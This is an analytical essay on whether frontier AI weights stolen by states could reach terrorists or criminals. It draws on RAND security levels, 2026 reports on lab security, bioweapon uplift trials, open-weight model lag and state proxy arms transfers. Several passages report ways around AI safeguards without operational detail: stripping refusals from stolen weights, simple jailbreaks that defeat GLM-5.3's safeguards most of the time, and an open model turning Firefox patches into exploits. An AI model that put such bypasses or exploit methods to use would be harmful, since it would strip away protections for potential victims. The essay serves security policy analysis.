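# Could frontier AI models stolen by states reach terrorists and criminals?

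## What is the concern, and how well are the models protected now?

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights through training, which means running huge quantities of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone with the file can run the model and alter it. Most of the money spent on a model goes into producing its weights. In its study of how to protect weights from theft, the American research institute RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Yet the weights take up only terabytes, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold.

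Governments have obvious reasons to want such a file, especially that of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The familiar worry is that a rival government steals the weights and catches up. A less familiar worry is that the stolen copy then reaches a terrorist group, a criminal gang or a lone individual. If that could happen, even a developer that fears only misuse by such people might have to defend its weights against foreign intelligence services, which is much harder and more expensive than keeping out criminals.

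### Why a stolen copy stays stolen

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and the service running, so the developer may not notice the theft for a long time, if ever. The copy is as good as the original, and so is any copy made from it. Because a copy can run without contacting the developer, the developer cannot shut it off. RAND therefore describes past leaks of leading models as irreversible, and points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

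A thief who runs stolen weights on other machines avoids most of the developer's safeguards. Ordinary customers send their questions to the developer's servers, where separate software can check the account, screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and keep a log that lets staff suspend suspicious users. None of this software comes with the weights. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, does come with them because it changes the weights themselves. But whoever holds the weights can train the model further to remove the refusals.

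According to RAND, a thief needs only two more things to use a stolen model freely. One is computing power to run it, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of text that average about three quarters of a word). The other is the model's architecture, the plan of how its calculations fit together. Architecture is harder to keep secret than weights because an engineer can memorize it, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

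### Two reasons to guard the weights, and what links them

Guarding model weights is meant to prevent misuse by non-state actors (terrorist groups, criminal gangs and individuals not acting for a government) and to stop a rival state from gaining a technological lead or closing one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion study on protecting the ideas behind the models, raises both concerns, warning that disclosure could erode technological leads and in some cases lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities.

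One way to set security priorities is to match each concern about a stolen model to the attackers most associated with it. On this view, developers worried about misuse should keep out criminals and terrorists, while stopping states matters only to those worried about states using the model to compete. Companies' safety policies fit this division because they often define the required protection by naming the attackers a model must be safe from. The division also has practical appeal because companies can defend against criminals but may not be able to defend against the best state attackers.

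Onward transfer undermines this arrangement. The term covers any transfer of stolen weights, intended or not, from a thief state (the government that stole them, or a body working for it) to a non-state actor. A government might give the copy to an armed group it sponsors. It might also guard the copy badly, employ someone who sells it, or release a model built from it. In each case the non-state actor gets the model without breaking into the developer's systems, so defences that would have stopped that group from stealing it directly don't help.

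Set out as an argument, the concern has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some states can steal weights that criminals and terrorists cannot steal for themselves.
2. A copy in a state's hands may travel on to a non-state actor.
3. The recipient could run the copy and do serious harm with it that would have been out of reach otherwise.
4. So a developer that wants to keep its model from non-state actors may have to stop states as well.

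The "may" in the conclusion matters because the premises require only that onward transfer is possible, not that it is likely, and possibility alone does not justify any particular amount of spending. The probabilities of the steps also multiply. If state theft, transfer after theft and serious harm after transfer each had a one-in-two chance (figures chosen only for the arithmetic), the chance of all three would be one in eight. The argument weakens over time, since a stolen model adds little once anyone can download an equally dangerous one for free. It also depends on states being able to steal models that criminals cannot, because a gang that could take the weights directly from a poorly defended developer would not need a state.

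### The attackers and the levels of protection

RAND's framework is meant to describe the size of that gap. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. It sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each including all the abilities of the class below. It then matches each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system could probably withstand those attacks.

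| Security level | Attack class it should stop | Who might mount such an attack | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyists; more experienced hackers trying every door at random | None specified |
| SL2 | OC2: professional but opportunistic efforts | Professional individual hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | None specified |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Two |
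| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | Four |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the best of those institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most | Eight |

A developer worried only about direct theft by non-state actors would therefore aim for SL3. One that also had to stop states would need SL4, or SL5 if it expected to be among a major power's top few targets. The OC classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence agency might send a routine phishing email one day and mount an OC5 campaign the next. By definition, an OC5 campaign can involve the equivalent of about 1,000 specialists working for years on a single target, with a budget of up to $1 billion and the use of a state's existing infrastructure.

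RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessed passwords and bribed employees to wiretaps, armed break-ins and military takeover. Experts helped score how feasible each was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight of the 38 were scored as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. These eight are the best concrete support for the first premise, since a company could defend well against every criminal method and still be vulnerable to them. The scores are rough estimates of whether a single operation could bring an attacker closer to the weights of an average technology company with only basic security, so they are not the odds of stealing weights from a leading AI developer. Repeated attempts would raise the chances of success.

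Higher levels require different kinds of protection as well as stricter ones. At SL3 the main aim is to reduce the number of ways in. Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and the company assumes that an attacker may already be inside. At SL4 the company builds its most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software, for example by physically limiting how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. A two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to leave through a connection capped at one megabyte per second, which gives the defenders time to notice. SL5 puts the weights, except those in active use for customers, on a network with no connection to outside networks, under protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible,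 and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. In an essay for the think tank IFP, members of the RAND team have since proposed a national sprint to get there.

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top. A few thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, good protection against criminals also stops states, so the indirect route needs no further defences. If the second group is right, the best-resourced attackers will succeed regardless, and a developer worried about onward transfer should spend any additional money on something other than preventing theft. The case for spending on SL4 and SL5 depends on better defences stopping some state operations that SL3 would let through.

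### What the December 2026 reports found

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not independently verify the story. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how well both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well short of what a defence against China would require.

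Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments. According to Faisal, the company replied that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, because many of the measures that separate SL3 from SL2, such as who may access the weights and through what software, are hard to judge from outside. RAND also says that its benchmarks are not a formal standard and that deciding which real systems meet them is controversial. A rating of "at or just below" could easily be off by a fair amount in either direction.

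However, Anthropic and its critics largely agree on the point that matters most for onward transfer, which is whether the company can stop a capable state. In an August risk report quoted by Faisal, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders and state attackers using novel chains of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker) as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the bar of defending against such attackers, and that it was investing heavily to get there. So even if the outside raters underestimated Anthropic's defences, the company has not claimed to be able to stop a capable state. Leaving sophisticated insiders out of scope is also consistent with a rating slightly under SL3, because RAND puts insiders in OC3, the class that SL3 is meant to stop.

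If the ratings are roughly right, the two companies can probably keep out most criminal groups but probably not a determined major power, which is close to what the first premise describes. A rating of "just below" still leaves the direct route partly open, most obviously to an employee who has been bribed or has a grudge.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's list of what companies would need to do to move up the scale. It includes cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures would cost money and could all slow the development of new models, which helps to explain why competing companies have not taken them already. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued that the labs could do a lot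 more and that the government should require it. Rosen also wanted the government to give the labs classified threat assessments and specialist help.

On 2 December, the same week the story appeared, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects communications and finance, Faisal writes. The agency says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. A state with an archive of intercepted messages would gain far more from such a discovery than a criminal gang would. This strengthens a state's motive for theft, but it is little evidence of whether the stolen copy would later spread to others.

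### Has a state ever stolen frontier weights?

RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites Meta's language model, which appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. RAND attributes neither leak to a government. The accounts of the *Financial Times* story describe companies as vulnerable to state theft but do not report that a theft has occurred. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) covered Anthropic's complaint in September 2026 that Chinese AI firms had tried to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities. Copying a model's abilities through its answers is different from stealing the model file. None of these sources confirms that a state has stolen a frontier model's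 weights.

Model weights could have been stolen without the public knowing. The most capable intruders usually stay hidden for years, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. A government that had stolen weights would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and the company that lost them might too, if it knew.

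The case for the first premise has to rest on what states can do and seem to want, for which there is better evidence. RAND cites US spy agencies' 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 alone, and a statement by an FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. On 4 December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US agencies with the help of AI tools. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says that the targets included sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. If that suspicion is correct, it would be surprising if a company rated at SL3 held out against the same hackers for long. The labs seem to take the threat seriously. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been hiring from the CIA, and quotes the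 head of the intelligence firm Strider as saying that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

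## What could a terrorist group or criminal gang do with a stolen model?

The argument's third premise was that a recipient could run the stolen copy and do serious new harm with it. It is fairly easy to check whether a recipient could run the model, because companies run large models every day. The potential for new harm is harder to check, because it depends on what the recipient wants to do and how much it could already do with open-weight models, which anyone can download for free.

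### Running the copy

The main expense is hardware. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the specialised chips that run it. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts that to 500 gigabytes, usually with a small loss in quality. A server with eight chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has 1,128 gigabytes in total, so the rounded model fits on one server and leaves more than half the memory free for the text it is processing.

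A group could rent such a server instead of buying it. Prices vary by supplier and contract, but at an illustrative $4 per chip per hour, the server would cost $32 an hour, or about $23,000 for a month of non-stop use. A successful ransomware gang could pay several times that. A lone extremist probably couldn't afford it for long, though a few hours a day would cost much less.

Some real models are larger than this example and some are smaller. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, too much for one such server. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters. It would fit on two of the server's eight chips. The leading American companies mostly keep the size of their models secret, so a model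 stolen from one of them might need more than one server.

The recipient also needs someone who can get the model working. This has become routine for open-weight models because companies and volunteers publish ready-made software for them. Nobody publishes software for a stolen model, so the recipient would have to write it from the model's architecture or get it from the thief. A state that had stolen the model and been using it would have working code and could pass it on with the weights. Without that help, the recipient would probably need an experienced machine-learning engineer, whom a gang could hire more easily than a terrorist cell could.

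Removing the model's refusals would often be easy, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Doing so can make the model slightly less capable.

Another option is to pay whoever holds the file to run it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers thieves who use stolen weights privately and thieves who offer a version without safeguards to many others. It judges both unlikely, partly because the weights are hard to steal and partly because Anthropic expects to notice a widely available copy and get it shut down. Both reasons are weaker when the thief is a state, because Anthropic does not claim it can stop states from stealing the weights, and a state that secretly supplied one group would not be making the model widely available.

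### Biological weapons

Testing whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon is harder. A good test measures uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it, so it needs a comparison group. Anthropic described one such trial in its February report. Participants had two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but none of Anthropic's models. The other group had Claude with its safeguards removed, which is roughly what a thief would have. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

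The control group scored 25% and the Claude group 63%, plus or minus 13 points, so access to Claude multiplied the score by about 2.5. That was below 2.8, Anthropic's threshold for its stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, but if the error margin is taken at face value, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 3. Anthropic applied the stronger protections because it could not rule out the need for them. Claude helped people write much better plans, but every participant still made critical failures.

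The trial is also out of date. It used Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and Anthropic did not repeat it for Opus 4.6, its best model in February 2026, because it saves these expensive trials for weaker models when it is unsure which protections they need. Claude Sonnet 4, which is less capable than Opus 4, raised scores only to 42%. If uplift grows with general ability, as that comparison suggests, the models worth stealing today would probably help more than Opus 4 did.

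In later tests, models did well on virology questions, but people using them still made mistakes over a long procedure. Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a multiple-choice virology test that includes images, compared with 22% for human experts. When PhD-level experts used a model to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, they made an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the more dangerous level of ability.

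This fits the view that the main obstacle is practical laboratory skill. Someone making a pathogen has to grow it, keep it alive and notice when a batch has gone wrong. People mostly learn these skills through practice, often alongside someone who already has them, and specialists call this tacit knowledge. Writing a plan does not test it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed commuters with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. If this view is right, a stolen model would do little for novices but could save a lot of time for a group with a trained microbiologist.

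Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Building an explosive is different from producing a virus, and one success doesn't show how many people tried and gave up. Still, the case is evidence against the view that written instructions are never enough. A model can also answer questions when the work goes wrong, which a manual can't do. Anthropic acknowledges that experts disagree on the point.

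A model without the company's filters would be especially useful for this kind of project because the work takes so long. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Tricking Anthropic's service for that long is difficult because the company fixes the workarounds it learns about. In February, it knew of no publicly available method that reliably bypassed its filters across the whole subject. People do try to get such help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and WDBO reports that one request was for help making a virus more harmful.

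In August 2026 Anthropic published a second risk report. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons rose, though no higher than "low", because of a lapse in safeguards. For eleven months Anthropic had left its filters off a set of contractor conversations, 133 million of them according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If missing filters on contractors' accounts were enough to change the rating, Anthropic's low estimates depend heavily on safeguards that a stolen copy would not have.

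The August report also reworded the threshold for novel weapons, meaning those more dangerous than any known agent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that the new wording covers only whether a model can "substitute for the scarce human expertise" and leaves out other ways it could help.

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, comes closest to describing what a stolen copy could do. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known weapons but judges that it falls short of the threshold for novel ones. It adds, however, that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The outside assessment *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and urges the company to run more tests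 with human participants. Those tests would help show how much of the danger is real, because judgments about the newest models rest largely on automated tests and expert opinion.

### Cyberattacks

Hacking requires no laboratory work. A model can write the attack code, test it, work out why it failed and try again, so ability on a test translates into harm much more directly than it does for weapons that require such work.

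Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave the open-weight GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model had up to 48 hours to work out which flaws the fixes repaired and build a web page that exploited them. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load the page for it to read a file on their computer and send it to the attacker.

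The team spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic practice environment, so a novice could not necessarily have repeated it for $1,000. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about the same total spending. The experiment also had no control group of hackers working without the model, so it does not strictly measure uplift. But the model did most of the technical work, which used to take experts a lot of time.

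AISI tested models on a longer attack, a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network. It thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model (one that customers can reach only through the developer's service) from November 2025. A full-length attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so real companies with good security would be harder to break into.

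Criminals can use these open-weight models now. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but other tests of Z.ai's models had similar results. Ament and colleagues got no refusals, although they had described their work as a security exercise. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

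Security researchers told Axios in June that such models were making advanced hacking much cheaper and more accessible (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes criminal hacking as an economy of specialists, with brokers who sell access to victims' networks and marketplaces for attack tools. He expects privately run models to let criminals supervise teams of AI agents through every stage of a break-in. This is a forecast, so it is little guide to how many gangs are doing this now. But if he is right, a gang could get most of what it wants from AI without a stolen model.

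### How far behind are the free models?

How much a stolen model would add depends on its lead over the best open-weight models. Researchers usually express this lead as a lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index of overall ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, applied a similar method to hacking ability alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete, and *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks. The table compares their estimates with AISI's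 and an earlier average from Epoch AI.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
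| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The lag in hacking looks longer than the overall lag, though part of the difference may be timing. Barry's estimate came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and early results led Ament and colleagues to think this model might be better at hacking than GLM-5.3. A lag measured on public rather than private benchmarks is also more likely to be too short than too long, because developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident.

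AISI found that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. Uren (2026) went further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that open-weight progress had made the debate about restricting Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, irrelevant. That claim was premature in June, because CAISI judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, to be significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in what a model can do.

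### The exposure window

Raschka counts from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, so the period that matters for theft, the exposure window, runs from a model's creation until openly available models match its dangerous abilities. Some models are never released. Mowshowitz points to one in the August risk report, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic describes as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and keeps for internal use.

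Suppose a developer finishes a model two months before releasing it, and open-weight models match its hacking ability seven months after release. The model then has an advantage over open-weight models for nine months. If a state steals the weights in the second month and a gang has its own copy running by the sixth, the gang gets three months of advantage. If the gang gets the copy in the tenth month, it could instead download a free model that is as good at hacking, easier to run and less likely to interest an intelligence agency.

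Three months could be valuable, depending on what the model can do. For cyberattacks, most of the extra danger from a stolen model comes early. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fasano and colleagues recount that Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, they judged that an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind had arrived. AISI describes such a lag as time for defenders to prepare. A gang that got a stolen copy of Mythos Preview in May could have looked for the same flaws before anyone had repaired them. If it had got the copy in October, it would have found fewer left.

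Biological weapons are different because there is no equivalent of a software update to protect against them, and Anthropic thinks robust defences are hard to build. A weapons project also takes months. A group could start with a stolen model and switch to a free, open-weight one once those caught up, so the theft would mainly give it an earlier start. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky biology tasks in the test. If open-weight developers removed dangerous knowledge from their models before release, a stolen model would keep its advantage in biology for longer and be more useful to a terrorist group.

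## Would a state give a stolen model to an armed group on purpose?

An armed group would gain most from a stolen model if it got a copy within a few months of the theft, and the quickest supplier would be the state that stole it. No public evidence shows a government stealing a frontier model or giving a stolen one to anyone. But states have a long record of deciding which weapons to give to the armed groups they support, often called proxies, and which to keep.

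### What the thief state would gain and lose

The most obvious reason to do so is that the group could harm the state's enemies while the state denied involvement. Armed groups that act as proxies already attack targets that their patron (the state supporting them) wants hit. A model that found flaws in an enemy's software or improved the group's drones could make those attacks more damaging without involving the patron's own forces. A state could also reward an ally with a copy of the model, which costs little to make.

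But the patron would lose control of the copy. It couldn't choose the group's targets or stop the group from passing the file to people the patron wouldn't want to have it. The patron's own banks and hospitals run much of the same software as its enemy's, so cyberattacks could hit them too, and an epidemic could spread to its own population. The victim might retaliate against the patron. If the patron stole the model to get ahead of its rivals, every additional holder would also put that advantage at risk.

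*Why Steal Model Weights?* does not list arming a proxy among the motives for theft, though Banerjee admits the list is hasty. The listed motives include misusing the model once its safeguards are gone, selling it to other states, and using an unreleased model to speed up the thief's own AI research. Banerjee also considers thieves who publish the weights out of ideology, but thinks states are unlikely to, because being exposed for stealing an American model would harm them diplomatically. The developer could easily check whether a published model was its own, for example by having trained it in advance to respond to a secret passphrase. Developers might then tighten their security, although Banerjee suspects that a thief would still get more chances to steal.

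Giving the model privately to one group is less conspicuous than publishing it, so these drawbacks apply less strongly. But each new holder makes the copy more likely to be discovered, and a state that cared more about being able to steal future models than about helping its proxy carry out attacks would keep the copy to itself.

Sales of stolen models between governments could also matter, because the states best at stealing models may not be the ones that arm the most proxies. Banerjee thinks a buyer might pay more than $100 million, but doubts the weights are worth that much when open-weight models are only months behind. Allies might also trade a model for something other than money. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already exchanging military knowledge. A proxy could therefore get a model from a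 government that had no part in the theft, but two governments would have to decide to share it.

### Why states might never hand over a nuclear weapon

The best-known argument against deliberate transfer concerns nuclear weapons. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) start with a leader who is considering using a terrorist group to attack an enemy. A leader with no fear of retaliation could attack directly and keep control of the operation. The handover therefore makes sense only for a leader who fears retaliation and expects to stay anonymous. Evidence on how often investigators find out who was responsible for an attack can help show whether that expectation is realistic.

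Lieber and Press used a database of more than 18,000 terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. Investigators are much better at identifying the group behind a deadly attack than behind a minor one:

| Attacks | Share traced to a group |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 deaths | 40% |
| More than 100 deaths | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, on the territory of the US or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

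Investigators must then trace the group to its sponsor. Here Lieber and Press rely on reasoning about incentives rather than on the database. They argue that a government would trust its survival only to a group it had worked with for years. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, their Belfer Center summary for policymakers, calls it implausible that Pakistan would rely on Hezbollah, a group sponsored by Iran. But intelligence agencies would already know about a long partnership. Most groups have only one or two sponsors, and Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism that had a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one. Lieber and Press expect the proof to come more from phone intercepts, informants and allies' tips than from laboratory analysis of the bomb's material.

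Handing over a weapon makes sense for a state only if the expected gain is larger than the chance of being identified multiplied by the harm from retaliation. If a leader put the gain at 20 and the harm at 100 (figures chosen only for the arithmetic), the chance of being identified would have to be below 20%. The attribution rates for deadly attacks are far above that, and retaliation for a nuclear attack would probably end the regime.

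The 97% figure comes from only 37 attacks, so the true rate could be in the high 80s. Many terrorist groups also claim their attacks, which makes them easy to identify, while a group protecting a nuclear sponsor would have a strong reason to stay silent. The absence of any known nuclear handover is also weak evidence that deterrence works if only one country could have made one.

Critics mostly accepted the conclusion but questioned how widely it applied. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied in *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). It found it fairly obvious that no sane government would hand over a bomb, and argued that terrorists were more likely to steal nuclear material and build one. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, pointed out that the material might come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani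 scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. She also asked what deters states from supplying other kinds of weapons, the more useful question for AI.

A reader of Lieber and Press's *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a blog post about the article, suggested that a government that gave terrorists a nuclear weapon could blame a rogue part of its own security services. Press replied by imagining an adviser proposing this to Iran's supreme leader. The regime's survival would depend on its enemies showing mercy after losing two cities, and Press predicted that the adviser would be hanged. The excuse would work better for a stolen model. One official can copy a file without the government's approval, and a victim that had lost money or data might accept an explanation that no country would accept after a nuclear attack.

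### Iran and the Houthis

States regularly give their proxies other weapons. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, says Iran has supplied advanced weapons and training since 2014 to the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen. By 30 April 2024, the Houthis had used missiles from Iran in at least 100 attacks on land targets and 56 on ships, according to a US intelligence report covered by Breaking Defense (2024).

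Iran has repeatedly denied arming the Houthis, but the weapons provide plenty of evidence that it did. An earlier Defense Intelligence Agency report, *Iran: Enabling Houthi Attacks Across the Middle East*, compared photographs of missiles and drones displayed in Iran with those the Houthis had fired and those found on smuggling boats. UN investigators had already examined debris from ten missiles and found markings that suggested they were made in Iran, The Jordan Times reported.

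The supply of weapons continued after it was exposed. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) describes further deliveries and a single seizure of 750 tons of illicit arms and equipment in June 2025. The panel had no arms expert, so it could not analyse the weapons in detail. In August 2026, members of the UN Security Council were still pressing Iran to end its support, according to Arab News' *Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia, Red Sea risk regional war* (2026).

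The arrangement gave Iran a lot of influence for its money. The UN panel reports that traffic through the Suez Canal fell by 70% and that the average cost of shipping a container rose from $1,660 in 2023 to nearly $6,000 in 2024. By September 2026, the Houthis had taken control of the Bab el-Mandeb Strait at the other end of the Red Sea. AlTaher, Harisi and colleagues (2026) note in *Shadow Man, IRGC flight and a secret meeting* that this could extend the pressure Iran already puts on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

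Attribution deters a patron only if serious consequences follow. In terms of the inequality, Iran's chance of being identified was close to 100%, but for years the consequences were bearable because retaliation for Houthi attacks fell mainly on the Houthis. Iran was later at war with the United States and Israel, but they had other grievances, above all its nuclear programme.

Iran's weapons also made the Houthis useful partners for other groups. The Houthis provide arms and training to Al-Shabaab, the Somali jihadist group, which in return helps them bring weapons through Somali ports, according to The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities*. This exchange shows that a proxy can make its own deals. It is not evidence that Iran's ballistic missiles have reached Somalia, because an earlier report by the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen described the smuggling between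 the two groups as involving small arms and light weapons.

Iran's control may also be weakening as the Houthis rely on it less. *How Seized Stockpiles, Iran and Chinese Parts Built the Houthis' Missile and Drone Arsenal* (Abdelrahman, 2026) traces the arsenal partly to captured Yemeni army stocks and to Chinese and Russian commercial networks. The UN panel has since found that the Houthis are making more of their own weapons, according to the Khabar agency's *Report of the UN Panel of Experts* (2026), a Yemeni account hostile to the group.

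### Which pattern would model weights follow?

A state would have to weigh what it gives up, how easily others could trace the gift, and whether it could reverse the decision later. A stolen model has little in common with a bomb or a missile on these points. The answers also depend on whether the state hands over the file or only lets the group use the model on the state's own computers.

| | Nuclear weapon | Missiles and drones | Copy of the weights | Use of a model the patron hosts |
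|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the patron gives up | Part of a small, expensive stock | Equipment it can replace | No equipment, but its exclusive hold on the model | Some computing power |
| Can the recipient make more? | No | Only with parts, skills and workshops | Yes, at almost no cost | No, though it can save the answers |
| Can the patron cut it off? | Not after delivery | It can stop sending more | No | Yes, at once |
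| Main ways to trace it | Intelligence, a short list of suspects, the material itself | Debris and seized shipments | Intelligence, or finding a copy | Intelligence and network traffic |

Tracing a stolen model to the state that supplied it would usually be harder than tracing a missile. An attack planned with a model leaves no equivalent of missile parts to examine, and malicious code may not show which model wrote it. Investigators would have to establish that the group used AI, that the model was the stolen one, and that a particular government had supplied it. The group could claim to have used an open-weight model, which would become more believable as those models improved. (A later section covers technical ways to trace a copy.) Many cyberattacks kill nobody, so they are closer to the 40% row in Lieber and Press's data than the 97% row, but the database covers terrorism, so it is only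 a rough guide to hacking.

Retaliation would probably be weaker as well. A government that supplied a model used to steal from banks might expect sanctions or cyberattacks in return, but not the destruction of its regime. But Lieber and Press's argument applies almost unchanged to help with a biological weapon that killed thousands. The patron might hope that the group's other sources of help would obscure its role, but it would be taking an enormous risk for a plot that could easily fail.

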